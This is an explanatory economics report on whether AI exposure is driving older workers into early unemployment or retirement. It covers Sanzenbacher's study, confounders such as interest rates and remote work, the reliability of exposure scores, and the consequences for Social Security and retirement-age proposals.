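Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach in a classroom, but complements tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. A newly qualified accountant may know the tax rules as well as Ruth does, and AI can apply them too. But Ruth has also learned over the years which clients tend to leave things out and which discrepancies are worth a phone call, and nobody has written that down for a model to learn from.

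The same software can therefore affect them differently, because applying the rules is the most skilled part of the new accountant's job but was the routine part of Ruth's. Scott Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, argues in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026) that AI can replace beginners in this way while giving experienced staff more time for work that only they can do.

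To test the idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for its reliance on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. Since late 2022, young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older people's has grown faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Only the pattern for older people remains statistically significant after adjusting for education.

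They also used Anthropic's data on how people use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, and as complementary if the user works through the task with Claude or learns from it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, each standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10 points less employment growth. Among people over 50, automation made almost no difference, and each standard-deviation increase in complementary use was associated with about 1.5 points more growth.

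However, the same regression includes how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks overall. For each standard deviation of overall use, employment of people over 50 grew by 3.7 points less, and the relationship was statistically significant only for this age group. Later usage data give a larger estimate, but it is too imprecise to rely on. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether AI has helped older workers on balance.

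Experience may also matter less in some occupations than in others. The instructions for the scoring model classify programming and accounting as codified knowledge, and negotiating, coaching and managing people as tacit. Accounting is also among the occupations with the most automated use of Claude. Sanzenbacher makes predictions for six occupations, and the predicted increases in exits are largest for programmers and accountants. If the theory is right, experience protects a 60-year-old manager more than it protects Martin or Ruth.

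### Wages in jobs that reward experience

If AI makes experience more valuable, employers should be paying more for it. Davis examined this by using wage estimates for 205 occupations to calculate each one's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn those starting out. The median premium is 40%. It is below 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners, and above 100% for lawyers, credit analysts and marketing specialists.

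Exposure to AI alone had no relationship with wage growth since late 2022. Davis therefore allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the premium. In simplified form:

wage growth = a + b × exposure + c × exposure × experience premium

In an occupation with no experience premium, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with 0.28 points less wage growth a year. At the median premium, the difference was 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In occupations with premiums higher than 90% of the others, more exposure was associated with about 0.2 points more wage growth.

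This supports the idea that AI complements experience, but only in some jobs. If the effect changes linearly with the premium, as the model assumes, the figures imply that exposure begins to help wages at a premium of about 49%. More than half of the occupations fall below that.

Average wages can also rise without larger raises if firms hire fewer beginners, because the remaining staff are more experienced and better paid on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking separately at people who stayed with the same employer. These workers' base pay, adjusted for inflation, grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, and not only among young people. Among new recruits, starting pay rose faster for older people in exposed jobs. Only the result for recruits suggests that employers have come to value experience more. Both differences were small, and base pay leaves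 out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### The jobs older graduates hold

Older workers may also be less at risk because of the jobs they have reached. In *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, Carlo Pizzinelli and Marina Tavares of the International Monetary Fund divide exposed occupations into those where AI is more likely to assist people and those where it is more likely to replace them. They base the division on conditions such as how serious mistakes would be, who is responsible for them, and how much of the work involves meeting people.

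Legal assistants, lawyers and judges, for example, are about equally exposed to AI. But a law firm would probably let AI do a legal assistant's research unsupervised before letting it take over a lawyer's main duties. Replacing judges would meet even more resistance.

Pizzinelli and Tavares applied this classification to survey data from 2010 to 2019. Among people with the same level of education, those aged 55 and over were more likely than younger workers to be in exposed jobs that AI would assist, and less likely to be in exposed jobs that it could take over. Older graduates were much more likely than older people without degrees to be in exposed jobs that AI would assist.

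Those jobs also have features that can encourage people to keep working. They pay more, and they more often allow remote work. Fewer of their workers report physical difficulties, though more of the jobs are stressful. If AI increases the number of such jobs, some people may delay retirement.

The classification is a prediction about what employers and customers will accept, not a measure of what AI has done so far. People may become more willing to let AI work unsupervised as it becomes more reliable. Workers also have to learn to use AI before they can benefit from it, and older workers have been slower to learn.

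An older graduate who loses a job will probably have more trouble finding another. Between 2010 and 2019, about 27% of unemployed young male graduates found work in a given month, compared with 18% of those aged 55 to 69. At those rates, the average search takes 3.7 months for the younger group and 5.6 months for the older one.

Older workers change industry less often, and the decline of manufacturing shows how much this can matter. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of employed men born from 1935 to 1944 who worked in manufacturing fell by more than 7 percentage points, while the share in lower-paid industries rose by about 9. Among men born from 1955 to 1964, almost all of the shift was from lower-paid industries to ones that paid better than manufacturing. Many of these younger men were beginning their careers, so they could choose a different path more easily.

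### Whether AI delays retirement

People whose skills become more valuable do not necessarily work longer. Higher pay gives them a reason to keep working, but it also helps them save enough to retire. Pizzinelli and Tavares cite research finding that people in better-paid groups of occupations retire later in Spain, while in Britain people in lower-paid groups do.

Experience with computers suggests that new technology can keep some people in work. In 2003, the economist Leora Friedberg found that older workers who used computers tended to retire later than those who did not. This is compatible with Hudomiet and Willis's finding that older people left early when their computer skills fell behind. But computer use may not have caused the later retirements Friedberg found. Someone who plans to work until 70 has more reason to learn new software than someone who plans to leave at 62. Educated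 people are also more likely to use computers, and they tend to retire later anyway.

Casas and Román (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence in the early retirement decision*, found that older Europeans were less likely to retire early if AI had already made progress in their occupation's tasks and seemed likely to make more. They combined survey data with separate scores for AI's past progress and its potential in each occupation. When they considered each score on its own, the reduction was significant only for people with higher education. For some combinations of education and occupation, AI was associated with a higher chance of early retirement.

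Casas and Román suggest that AI might delay retirement by reducing workloads, taking over physically demanding tasks and making it easier to work from home. But their measure of AI's progress dates from 2018, so they could not test the effect of systems like ChatGPT.

Their earlier work is also evidence against this view. In *Early retired or automatized?* (2023), they found that automation was pushing older Europeans out of work early, and recommended that governments combine higher retirement ages with training for workers at risk. AI can both assist people and automate their work, so its overall effect on retirement could differ between countries and change over time. *Technological Change and Retirement Intentions*, a research project at the Dutch pensions institute Netspar, is comparing the effects of robots, computers and AI in 20 countries.

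### If AI learns what experience teaches

Experience protects workers only as long as AI cannot do what they have learned through practice. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters how slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 would affect the American economy. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outperform all freelance software engineers and paralegals, write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the book's contract. Brynjolfsson and colleagues class negotiation as a tacit skill.

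In that scenario, the economists' median forecast has the participation rate for all adults falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The forecasts vary widely, and the 10th percentile is below 45%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

AI accounts for about 3.5 percentage points of the forecast decline among all adults, but the forecast does not show how much of the decline would come from older people. If AI mainly prevented young people from starting careers, most people now over 55 could still finish theirs. If it could also replace experienced workers, older people would lose the advantage that Davis describes and have less time than younger people to recover.

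The rapid scenario is one of several, but on average the economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. Evidence that experience protected programmers up to mid-2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will protect them in 2030.

### Whether steady headcounts contradict the Boston College study

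The payroll records appear to conflict with Sanzenbacher's results. Employment of people over 50 has kept pace in exposed occupations, but Sanzenbacher found that people over 55 in those occupations had become more likely to stop working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the share of employees leaving their firms had fallen since 2022 in every age group, in both the most and the least exposed occupations.

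But a payroll headcount measures how many jobs people of a given age hold, while Sanzenbacher followed individuals. People keep entering the over-50 group as employers hire them or existing staff turn 50. Someone who leaves a firm may also have found another job. The example below shows how this could work for 1,000 older employees in exposed jobs.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Employees aged 50 and over at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
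| Existing staff who turn 50 | +60 | +60 |
| People over 50 recruited | +130 | +100 |
| Leave for another employer | −90 | −40 |
| Leave and stop working | −100 | −120 |
| Employees aged 50 and over at the end | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The headcount stays at 1,000 in both years. Payroll records would show hiring falling from 130 to 100 and departures from firms falling from 190 to 160. But the number of people who stop working rises from 100 to 120, close to the increase from 99 to 121 that Sanzenbacher's model predicts for accountants.

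These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. If employers hire less, fewer people can move to a better job, so fewer leave their firms. Those who lose their jobs take longer to find another, as Ahn and Carollo's results suggest, and more of them are still out of work a year later. Exits from work can therefore rise even when fewer people leave their firms.

The payroll estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Sanzenbacher found. If the most and least exposed groups differ by 50 points on the Boston College exposure scale, Sanzenbacher's estimate implies about 1.4 extra exits a year for every 100 workers in the more exposed group. That adds up to about 5 over the three and a half years of the payroll comparison, even if nobody returned to work and employers replaced none of the workers who left. The range for people over 50 in the payroll data runs from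 −6.6 to 4.8 points, which includes a 5-point decline but excludes one as large as the 18 points among people in their early twenties.

Differences between the samples could matter too. Sanzenbacher included part-time workers and people over 70, and started at age 55 instead of 50. A rise in employment among people in their early fifties could hide a fall among those in their sixties. The main payroll sample also leaves out firms that closed and the workers who lost jobs as a result. Employment in the remaining firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns when they included part-time staff or firms that had entered or left the data, so these two restrictions probably explain little of the difference.

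Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found signs of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs. To compare payroll records directly with the Boston College study, researchers would need to follow individual employees over 55 and check whether they were on any employer's payroll a year later. ADP's records could show this only in part, because someone who disappears from them may have retired, become unemployed or joined a company that uses a different payroll service.

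## Whether the study can separate AI from other causes

Sanzenbacher's estimate measures an effect of AI only if, without AI, the gap in exit rates between more and less exposed jobs would have stayed as it was before ChatGPT. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Web developers and painters can leave work at different rates, as long as nothing except AI changed the size of that gap. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened since 2022 without AI.

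### How another cause could produce the same result

The invented figures below are exits per year per 1,000 older workers.

| | Less exposed jobs | More exposed jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| After: AI causes 20 exits | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| After: a hiring slump causes 20 exits and AI none | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| After: a hiring slump causes 35 exits and AI prevents 15 | 140 | 120 | 20 |

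The gap shrinks from 40 to 20 in all three cases, so the study would report the same result even if AI were keeping people in work.

Almost anything that hurt office workers after 2022 could look like an effect of AI, because jobs exposed to AI have a lot else in common. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) found that two of the most widely used scores mostly capture how much mental work a job involves. Scores of these two kinds supply almost two-thirds of Digital Planet's index. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compared 754 occupations and found that the more exposed ones had better working conditions, even within the same broad family of jobs. Brookings adds that exposure could be correlated with over-hiring in the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs or reliance on immigrant workers.

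### Technology hiring and interest rates

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Meta reduced its headcount by 22% after Mark Zuckerberg declared 2023 a "year of efficiency", according to *The professions trying to get ahead with AI are those most likely* (Pringle, 2025). Because programmers and web developers are near the top of the exposure scale, these cuts would make AI's effect look larger than it is.

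The best evidence on timing comes from Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026). *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* uses monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed groups. The gap began to close in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and disappeared in some later quarters. Risk in the most exposed groups then levelled off, but it would probably have kept rising if AI were the cause and more firms were adopting it.

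The records cover workers of all ages and miss people who don't claim benefits. They also show increases in office support, finance and engineering, so a slump confined to technology companies cannot be the whole explanation. Frank and colleagues hypothesize that a tax change may have contributed. From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years.

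Interest rates could have affected a wider range of jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, occupations exposed to AI seemed to have suffered a large setback after the launch, but the setback was no longer statistically significant once they let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure. Sanzenbacher's listed controls include share prices but not interest rates. Even a regression that included them would have little information to separate their effect from AI's, because rates were high for most of the period after the launch.

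Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, disagree that interest rates are a good explanation. They compared exposure scores with earlier estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to rates, and found that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. If this also applies to older workers, higher rates should have done more harm to jobs with less exposure, and the Boston College study would understate AI's effect. But they found that, after adjusting for changes at each firm, the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024, and they attribute earlier declines at least partly to other causes.

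Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations also began to fall early, in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, found little sign that AI caused a separate decline, and advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell at similar rates. Experienced workers therefore seem to have faced weaker hiring too. This fits the rise in unemployment that Sanzenbacher found, but AI was not necessarily the cause.

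The effects of interest rates and ChatGPT are slightly easier to separate in Sweden, where the central bank raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's launch. Researchers writing in ProMarket used that gap to study the decline in job advertisements, and found little evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

### Remote work, research cuts and AI start-ups

People can do most AI-exposed jobs from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work. If employers ordered staff back to the office after 2022, some older people might have left rather than resume commuting, and the study would attribute their exits to AI.

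A return to the office could explain less than it seems to. Most of the study's earlier interviews took place before the pandemic, when most of these people already went to the office. Going back should therefore not push exits far above their old level unless people had come to depend on working from home. It would also be more likely to cause retirements than unemployment.

Remote work may have protected older workers. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Taken separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior staff by 2025. Taken together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers prefer experienced people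 because beginners are harder to supervise and train remotely. That preference should help a 60-year-old accountant like Ruth find a job, which would make the Boston College study understate any harm from AI. But Lambert and Schindler measured the balance between junior and senior hires and did not examine why older people stop working.

Sanzenbacher gives no figures for the federal research cuts that may have exaggerated AI's effect. The control for public-sector work would not remove the problem, because it adjusts only for a constant difference between public and private jobs and because many researchers work for universities or contractors.

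The dates limit how much the cuts could explain. The cuts came under the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, so they could have affected only about 15 of the 29 months of final interviews after ChatGPT's launch. To produce the average rise of 0.50 points alone, they would have had to raise exits by about 1 point per 18 points of exposure in those 15 months. Sanzenbacher could test this by excluding everyone last interviewed after January 2025.

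The boom in AI start-ups has the opposite effect, because it hides some of the jobs lost to AI. There is some evidence of the boom among established companies. Pringle reports a Goldman Sachs survey from August 2025 in which 58% of analysts said the companies they covered were hiring at about the same pace as at the start of the year, but concentrating on AI roles. It is unclear how many of those jobs went to people over 55. AI created these jobs, so they belong in an estimate of its overall effect and would distort only an estimate of how many jobs it has replaced.

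### Limits of the data and the model

Because Sanzenbacher gives no figures for individual years, a gradual change that began long before AI could look like a sudden one. The midpoints of the two periods are about seven years apart, so if the exit gap had been narrowing by 0.07 points a year since 2014, that trend alone would produce the 0.50-point rise.

Another possible problem is that the published results list no separate term for the period after the launch. Such a term would absorb any change that affected all older workers equally. Without it, the variable for exposure after the launch partly acts as a marker for the period, because it is zero for everyone before and averages 54 afterwards. With the study's average score of 54 and standard deviation of 18, a 1-point rise in exits in every occupation would appear as a rise of about 0.3 points for each 18 points of exposure:

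false effect = general rise × 18 × 54 ÷ (54² + 18²) = general rise × 0.30

By this approximation, the exit rate, which averages roughly 13%, would have to rise by about 1.7 points across all groups to produce the whole result, and by about 0.9 points to produce the 0.28-point rise in unemployment. Ahn and Carollo found a rise of only 0.4 points in the less exposed groups, which would account for about 0.12 points of the result. A general wave of retirement should also have raised the estimate for retirement, which stayed near zero. The missing term could therefore have inflated the result but probably did not create it.

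The earlier period includes people whose last interview fell between January and November 2022, when jobs were unusually easy to find. If heavy hiring by technology companies kept workers exposed to AI in jobs during those months, the exit figure for the earlier period is too low and the later rise is overstated. But these interviews cover only about 15% of the earlier period. Even if the strong job market had lowered exits in those months by one point for each 18 points of exposure, it would explain only about 0.15 points of the 0.50-point rise.

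The Current Population Survey also changed its list of occupations in January 2020, for example by splitting web developers into web developers and web and digital interface designers. Digital Planet's scores fit the newer list better, so workers interviewed before the change are more likely to have an inaccurate score. Inaccurate scores weaken any measured relationship between exposure and exits. Because exposed workers used to leave less often, the study may understate their earlier advantage and how much of it they have lost.

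Sanzenbacher's way of matching scores to the survey's occupations has some support. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag tested two ways of doing this. Averaging the scores of the jobs in each category, much as Sanzenbacher did, came closer to their benchmark than a more complex method based on individual tasks.

Movers are harder to deal with, because interviewers return to the same address and do not follow people who leave it. If Martin sold his house and retired to Florida before his last interview, he would drop out of the study. Losing movers affects the result if the share lost changed over time. Suppose 100 programmers retire each year and 10 of them move before the last interview, so the study counts 90. If higher mortgage rates then discourage moving and only 5 move, the study counts 95 retirements, although the true number is still 100. That would exaggerate the increase if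 exposed workers are more likely to own homes. The study also loses unemployed people who move to take a job, so it misses their return to work.

Levanon's results, like Ahn and Carollo's, give reason to doubt the model's assumption that exits change smoothly as exposure rises. Levanon found that clerical and sales employment had fallen sharply while much professional and managerial employment had grown faster, although the two leading indexes score many professional jobs at least as high as clerical ones. If older workers have followed the same pattern, Sanzenbacher's single line averages large increases in exits from some exposed jobs with small increases, or even decreases, in exits from others. The model's predictions would then be too high for some professional jobs and too low for some clerical ones. Separate estimates for different levels of exposure, perhaps five, would show whether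 the smooth line is a reasonable summary.

### How much depends on the exposure scores

The same analysis could give different results depending on which AI exposure scores it used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three AI models rate the same tasks using Eloundou and colleagues' instructions. The models agreed on as few as 57% of the ratings, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. When Yin and colleagues used the ratings to estimate effects on individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In the county estimates, exposure had a significant negative effect with one model's ratings and an insignificant positive effect with another's.

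Accountants are among the occupations whose exposure ratings differ between AI models. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated them as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. A lower score would directly reduce the number of additional exits Sanzenbacher predicts for accountants.

Digital Planet's index combines several measures, so it is probably steadier than any one model's ratings. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* found that individual exposure scores predicted unemployment poorly between 2010 and 2020, but that a combination predicted it much better. This supports combining scores, but it also makes it harder for the Boston College study to attribute early exits to AI, because exposure was already related to unemployment before ChatGPT existed.

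Ratings from newer models may also differ less. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored jobs by how well AI could learn their tasks through trial and error, and the ratings from three recent models had correlations of about 0.87 to 0.90. But it used a different definition of exposure, so its results do not show how stable the older scores are. Sanzenbacher could test that by repeating the analysis with several scores, as Eckhardt and Goldschlag did.

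### Studies of workers of all ages

Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the same survey as Sanzenbacher and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. The share of workers who had left the labour force a year later was lowest in the most exposed group, and had been roughly flat since 2022.

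Part of the disagreement may come from the scores. Their main results use Felten and colleagues' measure, which makes up only 18% of Digital Planet's index. When they used GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, unemployment rose by about 0.2 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025, and another measure based on a language model gave a difference of 0.3 points. Their data also end more than a year before Sanzenbacher's, and their analysis does not adjust for education or pay.

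Ozkan and Sullivan (2025), in *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?*, did find a link when they compared changes in unemployment between 2022 and 2025 with both AI exposure and actual use of AI. In computing and mathematical jobs, 45% of workers used AI and unemployment rose by 1.2 percentage points, the largest increase of any group, according to Reason (2025). Pringle gives the correlation between use and rising unemployment as 0.57, so differences in use could account for about a third of the variation between occupations. But Ozkan and Sullivan did not control for other causes. CFO Brew (2025) quotes their warning that the results show "correlation, not causation", and that monetary policy might be responsible.

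In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory published a study for Anthropic, which develops Claude and so has an interest in the result. They scored each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could speed up and people were already using Claude for, giving more weight to tasks that Claude did with little human involvement. They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. The unemployment gap between the two groups had grown only slightly since ChatGPT's launch, and they could not distinguish the change from zero.

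Their method could detect a difference of about 1 point. If their two groups are 50 points apart on Digital Planet's scale, Sanzenbacher's estimate for unemployment implies a difference of about 0.8 points, which they could have missed. Their hiring results are harder to reconcile with the displacement view. The rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14% among people aged 22 to 25, but there was no such fall among people over 25.

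None of these studies estimates unemployment separately for people over 55, so none directly contradicts Sanzenbacher. But they make a large effect on all workers less likely, and they show that results can depend on the choice of score, period and comparison group. Brookings reviewed several such studies and judged the evidence inconclusive.

### Tests that would decide between the four views

Four further analyses could help to separate the explanations, because each explanation predicts something different.

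| Test | AI is costing older workers their jobs | Older workers are retiring to avoid AI | Wealth, ageing, the pandemic or other causes explain the exits | Experience protects older workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for each year | Unemployment in exposed jobs rises after 2022 and keeps rising as AI spreads | Retirement rises, mainly from 2025, as employers require AI | The change begins before ChatGPT, or follows share prices or interest rates | Any rise in exits is brief, and exposed workers regain their advantage |
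| Comparison with ages 45–54 | Unemployment rises at both ages, and more after 55 if older people struggle to find new jobs | Exits rise only among the older group, mostly into retirement | Industry slumps affect both ages, while wealth affects people close to retirement | Exits rise less among the older group |
| Firms that adopted AI and similar firms that did not | More job losses or less hiring of older people at adopters | More retirements at adopters | No difference | Fewer exits at adopters |
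| Planned and actual retirement ages | People retire early after losing a job | People retire early from jobs they could have kept | People retire early if their wealth rose, whether or not AI affects their job | People retire when they planned to, or later |

Sanzenbacher could produce the yearly estimates from data he already has. An effect of AI should grow over time, because the systems of 2023 could do far less than those of 2026. Frank and colleagues cite evidence that the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024.

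Dividing the later period into three would make the estimates less precise. The margin of error for all exits is already about 0.46 points either way. It would widen to roughly 0.7 points for each part, so a rise of 0.50 points in any one of them would not be distinguishable from zero. Matching each of a person's first four interviews with the one a year later, instead of only the fourth with the eighth, would provide more observations. But the survey asks about pay only at the fourth and eighth interviews, so the analysis could no longer control for earnings.

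Comparing older workers with people aged 45 to 54 in the same occupations, much as Hudomiet and Willis did for computers, would remove anything that affected both groups equally. If exits rose by 2.4 points among older programmers and by 2.0 among younger ones, for example, only 0.4 points would be specific to older workers. But if AI displaced programmers of every age at the same rate, the difference would be zero even though older people had lost jobs to AI. The increase in each age group therefore matters as well as the difference between them.

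All exposure scores are imperfect guides to actual AI use, a weakness that information on which firms use AI would address. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that exposure explains some of the variation in AI use across occupations, but far from all of it. Frank and colleagues argue that separating AI from other causes requires records that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Researchers have compared firms that advertise for staff to introduce generative AI with firms that do not, and found that junior employment fell at the first group relative to the second from 2023. The same comparison for people over 55 would be more informative than another exposure score. Firms that adopt AI may also be growing faster or cutting costs for other reasons, so researchers would need to compare firms that had similar trends before adoption.

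Data on when people planned to retire would help most in separating those who were pushed out of work from those who chose to leave. In the Health and Retirement Study, which Munnell and colleagues used, interviewers ask people when they expect to retire, interview them again every two years, and record their wealth and job losses. The results will take years, since someone who was 58 when ChatGPT came out will not turn 65 until about 2029, and the study includes few people in any one occupation. But it could show whether someone like Ruth retired because she could not find work, because she did not want to learn AI, or because she could afford to.

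## What earlier exits would mean for Social Security and employers

Congress will probably have to change Social Security before researchers can say why more older people in jobs exposed to AI have stopped working. The programme's retirement fund is due to run short in 2032, and many proposed changes assume that people can work longer. Sanzenbacher ends his brief by warning policymakers that AI could be pushing some workers to leave work earlier.

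### How small yearly changes add up

Even a small increase of five exits per 1,000 workers adds up, because workers face the higher risk every year. Suppose 1,000 accountants left work from the age of 55 at the rates Sanzenbacher's model predicts, 9.9% a year before ChatGPT and 12.1% afterwards, and none returned. At the old rate, 353 would still be working at 65, compared with 275 at the new rate. The average accountant would have worked about half a year less over the decade. The real loss would probably be smaller, because some people who leave find another job.

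Small changes in participation also involve a lot of people. *Workforce Participation for Older Americans* (2025), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, put the participation rate for people over 55 in early 2025 almost two percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. At 2019 rates, the country would have had close to two million more workers, though ageing accounts for part of that gap.

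The direct effect of AI-related exits on Social Security's finances would be slight. Employees and employers together pay 10.6% of wages into the retirement fund, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). For someone earning $1,410 a week, the average for the more exposed half of Sanzenbacher's sample, that comes to about $7,800 a year. If half a million more people stopped working, roughly what his estimate implies for one year across the whole older workforce, the fund would lose about $3.9 billion a year. In 2025 it collected $1,131 billion in payroll taxes and spent $200 billion more than its total income. Early exits pose a bigger risk to people whose retirement plans depend on a few more years of pay.

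### The shortfall in 2032

The trustees project that the retirement fund can pay full benefits until the last quarter of 2032, three months earlier than they projected a year ago. After that, its income would cover 78% of benefits, a 22% cut, which is also the figure in Sanzenbacher's column. That share would fall to 62% by 2100. Someone who is 58 now would be 64 when the cut came, and a monthly benefit of $2,000 would drop to $1,560. People who had already retired would lose the same percentage.

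Some accounts give the date as 2034 because they combine the retirement fund with the disability fund, which is in much better shape. Merging the two would require a change in the law.

The trustees attribute this year's worse long-term outlook to lower assumed birth rates, lower immigration and a 2025 tax law that reduces what the funds receive from taxes on benefits. The shortfall therefore exists regardless of how AI affects older workers. Sanzenbacher thinks an across-the-board cut would be too unpopular for Congress to allow, and expects some change to the programme before 2032. Many of the proposals would raise the retirement age.

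### Stopping work at 62 instead of 67

Raising the full retirement age, now 67, would increase the permanent cut in benefits for people who claim early. Suppose Ruth, the accountant, would receive $2,000 a month at 67. She can't find another job, so she claims at 62 and gets $1,400. Her benefit is reduced by 5/9 of 1% for each of the first 36 months before the full retirement age, and by 5/12 of 1% for each additional month. The table shows what she would get if Congress raised the full retirement age but kept these reductions and still let people claim at 62.

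| Full retirement age | Stops work and claims at 62 | Works until 67 and claims then |
|---|---|---|
| 67 (now) | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| 69 | $1,200 | $1,733 |
| 70 | $1,100 | $1,600 |

The second column of benefits agrees with published estimates. ThinkAdvisor's *What a 26% Haircut for Wealthy Recipients Could Mean for Social Security* (2025) gives a cut of about 13.3% for a two-year increase in the retirement age, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Raising Social Security’s Retirement Age Would Cut Benefits* gives a cut of nearly 20% for an increase to 70.

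Raising the full retirement age reduces monthly payments for everyone, but people who can keep working can make up the difference. If the full retirement age were 69, a colleague with the same earnings could still get $2,000 a month by working two years longer. Ruth could not, unless she had enough savings to live on while she delayed her claim. She collects five more years of payments by claiming at 62, so claiming early is not necessarily a bad bargain. But a higher full retirement age would make each payment smaller without giving her any more of them.

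If Congress did nothing, the 2032 cut would reduce her $1,400 to $1,092, about what she would get if the full retirement age were 70. But Congress would probably phase in a higher retirement age, as it did with the last increase, passed in 1983, so people already near retirement would escape most of that reduction.

Raising the retirement age gradually would also save too little to prevent the shortfall on its own. IBTimes UK's *Inside the Republican Plan To Raise the Retirement Age to 69* reports that the plan, with related changes, would save about $224 billion between 2024 and 2033. The fund's gap in 2025 alone was $200 billion.

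### Raising the age only for high earners

Sanzenbacher's main concern is a proposal to raise the retirement age only for the top 40% of earners. He does not name its author, but the description fits a plan by Wendell Primus, an economist who advised former House speaker Nancy Pelosi for almost two decades. Munnell (2025) explains in *This Trend Has Important Implications for Social Security’s Full Retirement Age* that the age would gradually rise to 70 for the top fifth of earners, rise by less for the next fifth, and stay at 67 for everyone else. This would close 16% of Social Security's 75-year deficit.

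Alicia Munnell, a senior adviser at Sanzenbacher's research centre, supports the plan because high earners live longer and so collect benefits for longer. Men in the top fifth of earners who reach 62 can expect to live about 10 years longer than men in the bottom fifth. She also argues that high earners are the ones who can work longer.

Sanzenbacher questions that second argument. High earners have usually found it easier to keep working, but he writes that they are also the workers most exposed to AI, and their advantage may be shrinking. In remarks to CNBC reported by TheStreet, he said that higher-income people will probably face bigger benefit cuts than others and are therefore "the very people" who need to work longer.

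In his own study, programmers and accountants still leave work less often than painters or care aides, even after the predicted increases, so on average they can still work longer. The life-expectancy argument doesn't depend on AI. The study therefore weakens the case for the plan but doesn't overturn it.

High earnings and high exposure to AI also overlap less than Sanzenbacher's column implies. Many clerical workers are highly exposed but not well paid. Managers are often well paid, but Ahn and Carollo placed them in a group where unemployment had risen no more than among cooks and cashiers. A rule based on earnings would treat a hospital executive and a laid-off programmer alike.

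The timing of the earnings calculation could make this worse. Munnell asks whether officials should calculate a person's lifetime earnings at 50 or at 55, since people need some warning of when they can retire. Either way, a programmer who earned well until 55 and lost the job at 57 could have a retirement age of 70 and no work. Calculating earnings later would reduce such errors but leave people less time to plan. In ThinkAdvisor's *This Social Security Blueprint Would Raise Retirement Age for High Earners* (2025), Maria Freese of the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, an advocacy group, objects that people with fluctuating incomes might never know exactly when they could retire on full benefits.

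Another part of the plan would affect people at any level of pay whose careers end early. It would base benefits on a worker's best 40 years of earnings instead of the best 35 (Munnell 2025, *Here’s a Proposal to Fix Social Security that We Could Enact Today*). Someone who worked steadily from 22 to 58 has 36 years of earnings, which is enough under the present rule. The new rule would count four years as zero, lowering the average by 10%.

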